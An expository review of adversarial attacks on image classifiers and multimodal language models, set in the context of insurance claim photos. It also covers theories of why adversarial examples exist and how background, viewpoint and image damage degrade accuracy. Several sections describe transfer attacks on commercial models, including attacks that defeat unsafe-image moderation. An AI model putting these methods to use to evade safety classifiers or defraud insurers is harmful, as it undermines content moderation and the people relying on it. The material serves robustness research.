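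The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so an attacker can target the encoder alone. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a gradient attack of this kind, which doesn't need gradients through the rest of the model. Against a closed model, attackers use open encoders as stand-ins. They choose a target picture, such as a market street, and search for a small change to their own picture that makes the encoders' outputs for it resemble those for the target. They then submit the changed picture, hoping that the closed model will also interpret it as a street.

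Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on a closed model works only if the change to the picture affects the model's encoder, which may have a different design, and the effect carries through the projector and language model into the answer. They checked whether models rely on the same parts of a picture by comparing the 20% of patches that mattered most to each. For a CLIP encoder and LLaVA, an open multimodal model, the overlap score was 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the roughly 0.111 expected from two random selections of that size. The overlap doubled to 0.223 when the patches were those that CLIP linked most strongly to a caption. This helps explain why older attacks often failed to transfer and why newer ones target the content that a caption would mention.

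### Results on frontier models in 2026

Four papers published between May and October 2026 report results on commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the oldest set of models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most, 24. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) included models that were recent in August 2026. All three created their adversarial images without querying the target model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared that approach with one that first sends the target 121 queries per image.

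In their main tests, the target model describes the altered picture and, separately, the target picture. A language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and success depends on this rating rather than on a wrong label. Three of the groups count a rating of about 0.5 or more as a success, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require only 0.3 in their main tests but also report results at 0.5. The table therefore gives success rates in per cent at 0.5 for all the groups it covers, by model and budget. The figures from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy are for the version with queries.

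| Model | Nie and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | Nie and colleagues, ε = 16/255 | Jia and colleagues, ε = 16/255 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 77.2 | 67.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 55.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 59.6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 81.6 | 74.4 | 31 |
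| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 82.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53 | 80.9 | 78.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 77.6 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 85.7 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59 | 83.2 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 79.7 | – | – |

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the three GPT-5.6 models resisted more often than GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The perturbation budget matters more than how new the model is. Nie and colleagues measured an average success rate across six models of 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. At 4/255, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attacks succeeded on 26% of pictures against GPT-5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, even at their more lenient threshold of 0.3. The highest success rates therefore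 come from changes that people have a fair chance of spotting if they look.

The figures also depend on the attack and the set-up, so they don't show which models are safer. FOA, an older attack, succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47.4% of cases for Jia and colleagues but in only 20% for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, even though they used the more lenient threshold. At that threshold, 121 queries raised success on GPT-5 only from 93% to 97%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 pictures.

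The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. For GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues report 60.8% success at 0.5, 31.8% at 0.7 and 3.0% at 0.9. Their attack usually conveyed the main subject but seldom the details. Some of the answers that Nie and colleagues publish mix the two pictures, such as one that describes sheep from the target picture riding in a Yamaha vehicle from the original. A few models called the picture surreal or distorted, which a company could use as a warning sign.

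Only Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report having people check the automatic verdicts. Three people judged 300 answers without seeing the automatic result. They counted 77.7% as successes by majority vote, compared with 79.3% for the language model at the 0.3 threshold. The two verdicts agreed on 93.7% of the answers, so the automatic score seems a fair substitute for human judgment of whether a description matches the target.

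For an insurer, the measure has a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues instructed the scoring language model to ignore fine details and judge whether both texts describe the same thing. "A silver car door" and "a silver car door with a small dent" would probably score high, although an insurer would refuse a claim based on the first description and pay one based on the second. Nie and colleagues made a model describe a butterfly as a man asleep among cats, which is impressive but doesn't show that the same attack can make the model add or leave out a dent.

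Two further experiments by Nie and colleagues are closer to image classification, because they measured errors against existing answers or labels. In the first, six models answered questions about pictures. Their average accuracy, on a scale that gives part credit when people's own answers differ, fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones. In the second, the models had to decide whether a picture was unsafe, for instance because it showed violence, which is a yes-or-no decision that companies automate. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 65.7% before and 1.0% after.

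Letting the model reason for longer did not help reliably. On GPT-5.5, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded on 64% of pictures without reasoning and on 70% with high reasoning effort. Across six commercial models, ordinary JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of the attack by Jia and colleagues only from 85.5% to 80.3%, in a smaller test with 100 pictures per model. But the pictures in these studies were only 224 by 224 pixels, and none of the tests sent a full-size photograph through a phone app that shrinks it first.

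### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many security practitioners doubt that these attacks resemble what criminals do. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign works against any model, in any light, and requires no mathematics. They accept that some attackers must keep a picture's content intact, such as people who stream pirated broadcasts past a copyright filter. But those attackers can crop the picture or add a border instead of making faint changes.

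In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial image-recognition detector. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or altering a company's logo, and there was no sign that they had calculated anything. Without dismissing research on attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system around the classifier and to account for the cost of an attack, since attackers normally choose the cheapest method that works.

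One reply is NIST's point that gradient attacks test a system against the worst case, which is a good reason to run the tests but doesn't show that such attacks are likely. Another is that a successful attack with faint changes would go unnoticed, so its absence from case files proves little. This is somewhat persuasive for insurance, where few people would inspect the pixels of the images in a claim that the system had already paid. But missing evidence can't support any estimate of how common such attacks are.

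The reply that has gained most since 2022 is that these attacks have become easier to carry out. An attacker does not need to understand gradients if software handles them. Nie and colleagues have released code that takes between about 86 and 245 seconds per picture on a single consumer graphics card, depending on the settings. Running it requires no account with the target company and leaves no trail of suspicious queries. Apruzzese and colleagues described what attackers did when such attacks on commercial models were harder, so their observation may not hold as the difficulty falls.

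Even simple adversarial tools are useful to an attacker only if they work better than simpler alternatives, which depends on what the attacker needs people to see. Someone filing a damage claim for an undamaged door needs people as well as the classifier to see damage, so editing a dent into the picture works better. Someone posting violent pictures needs viewers to see the violence and the moderation system to miss it, which the pictures made by Nie and colleagues achieved.

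## Explanations of why small changes have large effects

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. If the cause is a flaw in how engineers build or train networks, better engineering might remove it. If the cause lies in the images themselves, a more accurate classifier could be just as easy to fool. Transfer is a useful test of any explanation. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, and a defect peculiar to the first network would not explain why.

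### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes have large effects because deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because gradient descent works well on them, but in a linear model tiny changes add up, as in the worked example above. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, or overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training pictures.

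Besides the success of their one-step attack, they gave two kinds of evidence. They moved a handwritten 4 further along the attack direction and found that the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, with the same wrong label over a wide range of step sizes. They also tested a strongly non-linear classifier, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to pictures close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. An insurer's system would pass such unsure answers to a person. However, these networks also perform badly when an object's appearance varies in ordinary ways.

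On this account, attacks transfer because a change to an image only has to point roughly along the slope of the loss, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

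*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise that classifiers respond almost linearly to small changes. Many networks divide the possible inputs into regions. Within each region the score is an exact weighted sum, and the weights change at the border. In the paper's tests, an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more borders than a random one. However, the number of borders does not show how much the weights change at each, and if they change only a little, the changes to the score still add up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise a more damaging objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which is that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Linearity also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot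 see.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not on how networks work. In such a space, a region can take up a tiny share of the volume and still come close to almost every point. Even if a classifier is rarely wrong, almost every image could therefore be close to one it misclassifies.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied why small changes have large effects by training a network on an artificial task. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point,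 while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

They then proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10. Doubling it would mean cutting the error rate to less than two in a million. But adversarial examples are not inevitable even here. A simpler network that suited the task, trained on a fresh supply of points throughout, learned a perfect boundary and had none.

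Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial version within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

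U measures how tightly the pictures of the class cluster. If all combinations of pixel values were equally likely, U would be 1, and the probability would exceed 99.9% at ε = 1. Real pictures are much more clustered. If each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit could take values in only half of the range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴. The formula would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 9.3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by a third of the full range.

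The number of pixels matters less than the variety of the pictures. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest change able to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the ℓ2 size of the picture, so enlargement does not make the task inherently more fragile. Ordinary classifiers did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixel values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training.

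These theorems apply to any way of assigning labels, including a person's. If they greatly limited robustness on ordinary photographs at small perturbation budgets, people would misread slightly altered pictures as badly as networks do. Gilmer and colleagues also found evidence against simply extending their result to real images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of handwritten digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was much more fragile than the geometry required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Geometry does little to explain transfer either, since it gives no reason for two networks to make errors in the same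 places.

### Too few training examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. In their simplest model, a picture is a list of numbers, each the sum of a weak signal that depends on the class and random noise that can be much stronger.

In this model, using a single labelled example as the weights gives an accurate classifier. On a new picture, the signal adds up over all d numbers while the noise mostly cancels out. But the weights still consist largely of noise, and an attacker can exploit every one of them by pushing each number in the picture in the most damaging direction. Averaging many examples reduces this noise. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) restate the result that robustness under an ℓ∞ budget takes on the order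 of √d examples instead of one. For the 150,528 values in the driver's photograph, √d is about 388, though the theory leaves out constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that in the same model one labelled example is enough for robustness if there are sufficient unlabelled ones. An insurer with millions of unlabelled photographs could benefit from this if real pictures behaved like the model.

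Transfer is harder to explain this way. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures would pick up different noise, so their weak spots should mostly differ, yet Szegedy's group found that attacks transfer even between such networks. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a more direct problem, because it suggests that adversarial changes contain information that is useful on new pictures, while noise from a small sample would not be useful there.

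### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They picked a target class for each training picture. In one version, the target was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every dog had the target "frog".
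3. They used PGD to alter each picture until the classifier tended to give the target label. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly.
4. They relabelled each altered picture with its target class. To a person, the new training set looked like a collection of mislabelled photographs.
5. They trained a new classifier on this set in the ordinary way.
6. They tested the new classifier on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

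They repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups of animals. The new classifiers did far better than people would expect from their training labels:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
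| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the bottom row, a classifier that had learned from visible shapes would have labeled every test dog a frog and scored close to zero, while random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The new classifier must have learned largely from the faint changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

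E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. For example, in an insurer's photographs, dented panels might tend to have a slightly different fine texture from undamaged ones. This texture would help the network to identify dents, but an attacker might reverse the difference by changing each pixel value by two levels. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using the texture.

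In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed these features instead. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each CIFAR-10 picture, altered an unrelated picture until the network's internal responses to the two were similar. The resulting pictures contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave a robust accuracy of 4.5% at that budget. Changing only the training pictures therefore raised robust accuracy greatly, though not to the 82.5% that adversarial training reached.

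This account explains transfer, since separate networks can learn the same non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

*Distill* published several replies in 2019, along with responses from the original researchers. One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether robust features had leaked into the altered images. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the set with random labels, so leakage accounts for part of that result. After training on the set with the next class as the label, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result looks sound.

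*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process called distillation, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that passing on useful features is just what they had proposed.

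In the most informative reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they fooled the target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong label on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a new network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. One trained on the examples that did not transfer classified 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class on the list, as a network would if it had learned from the visible objects.

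Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples on a task that, by any reasonable definition, has no non-robust features. The network had to distinguish almost entirely black pictures from almost entirely white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. The network was robust after one pass through the training set, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a tiny change could flip its classification of almost any test picture. Labelling errors may therefore be a separate source of fragility.

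Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are just bugs and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and useful features, since the examples that did not transfer also taught a new network almost nothing. They also argued, against Wallace, that distillation alone does not explain why only one of Nakkiran's two tests worked, since the wrong labels came from a trained network in both. Their answer makes non-robust features the best-supported explanation of transfer.

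The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran considers it empty because every set of pictures has non-robust features under it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and disputes that non-robust features do. This objection would limit how general the features are, but it would not overturn the results for classifiers trained on labels, as insurers' classifiers usually are.

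### Superposition

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores what it learns from its training pictures, which non-robust features do not describe. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. If few features are active at once, the network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

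Interference between features is normally small, but an attacker can make it add up. If a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of the others by 0.1 raises the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples in a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training made the models more robust and also reduced superposition.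 Interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust models they compared as in the robust ones.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how superposition varies with robustness. They took versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to different levels of robustness, and fitted sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Images perturbed with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last layer they examined. But the measure is indirect, since a layer's output could become easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Nobody reduced superposition in a real network to see whether it became more robust. The account also explains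 transfer only if separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this explanation to the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used the same toy model with artificial data in which 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, represented robust features, and 70 weak features, multiplied by 0.2, represented non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

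The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input size, or roughly 1 under these settings, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The budget was therefore several times what an attacker needed to erase or fake any weak feature. The model also had no labels to predict, so the weak features were not "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate their distinction and that the next step is to test real networks.

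### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations answer different questions and can all be partly right. Non-robust features describe what a network learns, superposition describes how it may store those features, and linearity explains how small changes add up to a large one. The need for more data is consistent with the account based on non-robust features because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, a network that must ignore those features has less information in each picture and so needs more pictures. Geometry limits what any classifier can achieve, but the results on handwritten digits suggest that real networks are far from that limit. Nakkiran's experiments rule out only the claim that all adversarial examples have the same cause.

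The accounts conflict over what would make an ordinary classifier robust. Ordinary training on many more photographs should help a great deal if the main cause is noise from small samples, but not if the cause is patterns that really predict the label, because the classifier would still benefit from using them. The commercial multimodal models that failed in the 2026 tests almost certainly learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains. This favours the second explanation, although the models' makers did not build them to test it.

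To test whether superposition makes image classifiers easier to fool independently of non-robust features, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real classifier without adversarial training, keep its training images and clean accuracy the same, and then attack it. They could also repeat the relabelling experiment with it to check whether it still relied on non-robust features. If it did but was harder to fool, superposition would be a cause in its own right. If it became harder to fool only when it stopped using those features, the reduced superposition would look like a side effect. Nobody has yet managed this test, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in real networks.

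## Errors caused by background, viewpoint and image quality

Training that rewards only accuracy leads networks to rely on non-robust features and also on features that anyone can see, such as the pasture behind a cow. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training pictures but not in the pictures the classifier receives later. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives several examples. Most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most labelled "tench" show someone holding the fish. Some networks that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

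A shortcut can cause errors even without an attacker. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) sent pictures of cows to a commercial labelling service. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in a pasture, but did not include "cow" among its top five labels for a cow on a beach.

### Four changes that need separating

Let P(x, y) be the distribution of pictures x and correct labels y behind the training and test sets, and let Q(x, y) be the distribution in use. Researchers call any difference between P and Q a distribution shift. Context shift is narrower: it is a distribution shift in which the background, viewpoint, lighting, camera or place differs. Test accuracy measures performance under P only. It helps to split the distribution into two parts:

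P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x | y) describes what pictures with that label look like. The second part can change in three ways, often at once:

- The pixel statistics change because of noise, blur, compression or a new camera, although the scene is the same.
- The surroundings change, so that the same kind of object appears in a different place or against a different background.
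- The viewpoint changes, and the camera sees the object from an unfamiliar angle or distance.

The first part, the class frequencies, can change even if the pictures in each class look the same. Suppose half of an insurer's training photographs show a damaged door, and the classifier gets 90% of each class right. On similar photographs, 90% of the doors it labels "damaged" are damaged. The insurer then uses it on photographs from policy renewals, where only 5% of doors have damage. Out of 1,000 doors, the classifier flags 45 of the 50 damaged ones and 95 of the 950 undamaged ones, so only 32% of its "damaged" labels are correct. The insurer can largely correct for this by adjusting the classifier's thresholds. This helps much less with the other three changes, because they make the scores themselves less informative.

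### The same animals at new camera sites

Wildlife cameras triggered by heat or motion are well suited to measuring how location affects a classifier, because each camera stays in one place and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as coyote and bird. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested it on pictures the same cameras took on odd days and on pictures from nine other cameras.

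| What the network saw | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the part containing the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new cameras, so class frequencies probably don't explain the difference in error rates. Cropping out most of the background roughly halved both rates, but the error rate at new cameras was still 2.4 times as high as at familiar ones, so the background isn't the whole explanation either. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also varied between sites.

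Both sets of cameras were in one region with the same animals. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy can collapse in an entirely new region, partly because some species there were not in the classifier's training data. The paper suggests finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local pictures.

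### Swapping the background

Photographs from new places differ in many ways, so Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from pictures of either the same class or a random class. Pasting leaves visible traces in both cases, so the difference in accuracy between them measures only the effect of a misleading background.

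A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the objects correctly on backgrounds from their own class and 76.3% on random ones. Across the networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points, compared with 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the second group depended more on backgrounds. The worst backgrounds did far more harm than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class.

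Backgrounds also provide evidence of what object a picture shows. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed still classified 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the ordinary test pictures correctly. A network that ignored backgrounds would therefore be less accurate on pictures of objects against their usual backgrounds.

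*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested how 35 models, including versions of CLIP, handle increasing mismatch between an object and its background. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled in the gaps and pasted in objects from other classes, ranging from closely related to completely unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, with about 1,000 classes to choose from.

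The steady decline depends on the measure of distance. Bersch and colleagues counted two classes as close when ordinary classifiers used similar weights for them, and distances based on word meanings produced different curves. Natural scenes caused most of the decline, while in scenes with buildings or rooms accuracy more often rose as the mismatch grew. The result therefore doesn't predict how a classifier of car doors would react to a move from workshops to driveways.

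One of the networks misidentified some objects even though many parts of the picture pointed to the right one, because its final answer did not reflect those parts. Using them to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but only on the pictures Bersch and colleagues had used to develop the method. Multimodal models may have a related weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how they can report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present.

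### Noise, blur and other damage to the picture

For years the standard test of how classifiers handle poor image quality was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's test images, each at five strengths. In a typical result for the time, reported by Kirichenko and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the clean images correctly but only 39.8% of the altered ones.

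One proposed reason was that networks depend on texture, which noise and blur disturb. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually classify such pictures by shape, but the standard ResNet-50 did so in only 21.4% of cases. To reduce this reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of paintings, which removes the original texture. The figures below, from Kirichenko and colleagues, are percentages.

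| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Decisions by shape | Clean ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| Repainted | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 20.5 | 76.8 | 42.3 |

The repainted pictures seem to have helped because the mixed training sets were more varied, not because they made the network rely on shape. The network that used shape most did worst on damaged pictures, and the network in the bottom row did better than the standard network without using shape any more often.

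ImageNet-C is now a weak test for models trained on pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a good score may only mean that the model was trained on similar damage. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares. They tested 58 image models, two multimodal models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Both the models and the people had to choose among 16 broad classes. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

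| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Stickers | Bright and dark squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best image model | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 7.0 | 23.4 |

The best models outperformed people on average, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite. But they made different mistakes from people. On the sticker pictures, they probably used the background that remained visible, so part of their advantage may come from a shortcut that happened to work. Both multimodal models date from 2024, and their results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

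In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 newer multimodal models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. How bad a picture looked to people was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. Averaged over nine of the models, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the more visual of two question sets, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and warping. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than all but three of the 42 other distortions at full strength. These faults are realistic for an insurer, whose software routinely resizes photographs and can turn one upside down by ignoring the orientation stored in the file.

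Such drops are larger than they seem, because a model can answer some questions without the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B got 90.2% right with the pictures and 42.0% without them, so its worst drop, 30.2 points, was 63% of the 48.2 points the pictures had added. Most mild distortions, however, lowered a typical model's accuracy by no more than one point. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), another test of question answering, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.3% between the first and third levels of blur but rose from 56.8% to 60.5% between the same levels of overexposure. Differences of a few points in such tests may be due as much to the choice of pictures as to the distortion.

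### Unfamiliar viewpoints

Viewpoint is harder to isolate than noise or background, because photographing an object from a new angle usually changes the background too. ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles, but it also varies the backgrounds. A low score on ObjectNet therefore can't be attributed to viewpoint alone.

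Computer models of objects give researchers more control over viewpoint. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used three-dimensional models of household products, rendered from 72 directions five degrees apart, with varied lighting and camera height. It found that a network's internal description of an object can be unstable from some viewpoints, which significantly affects the tasks that use it.

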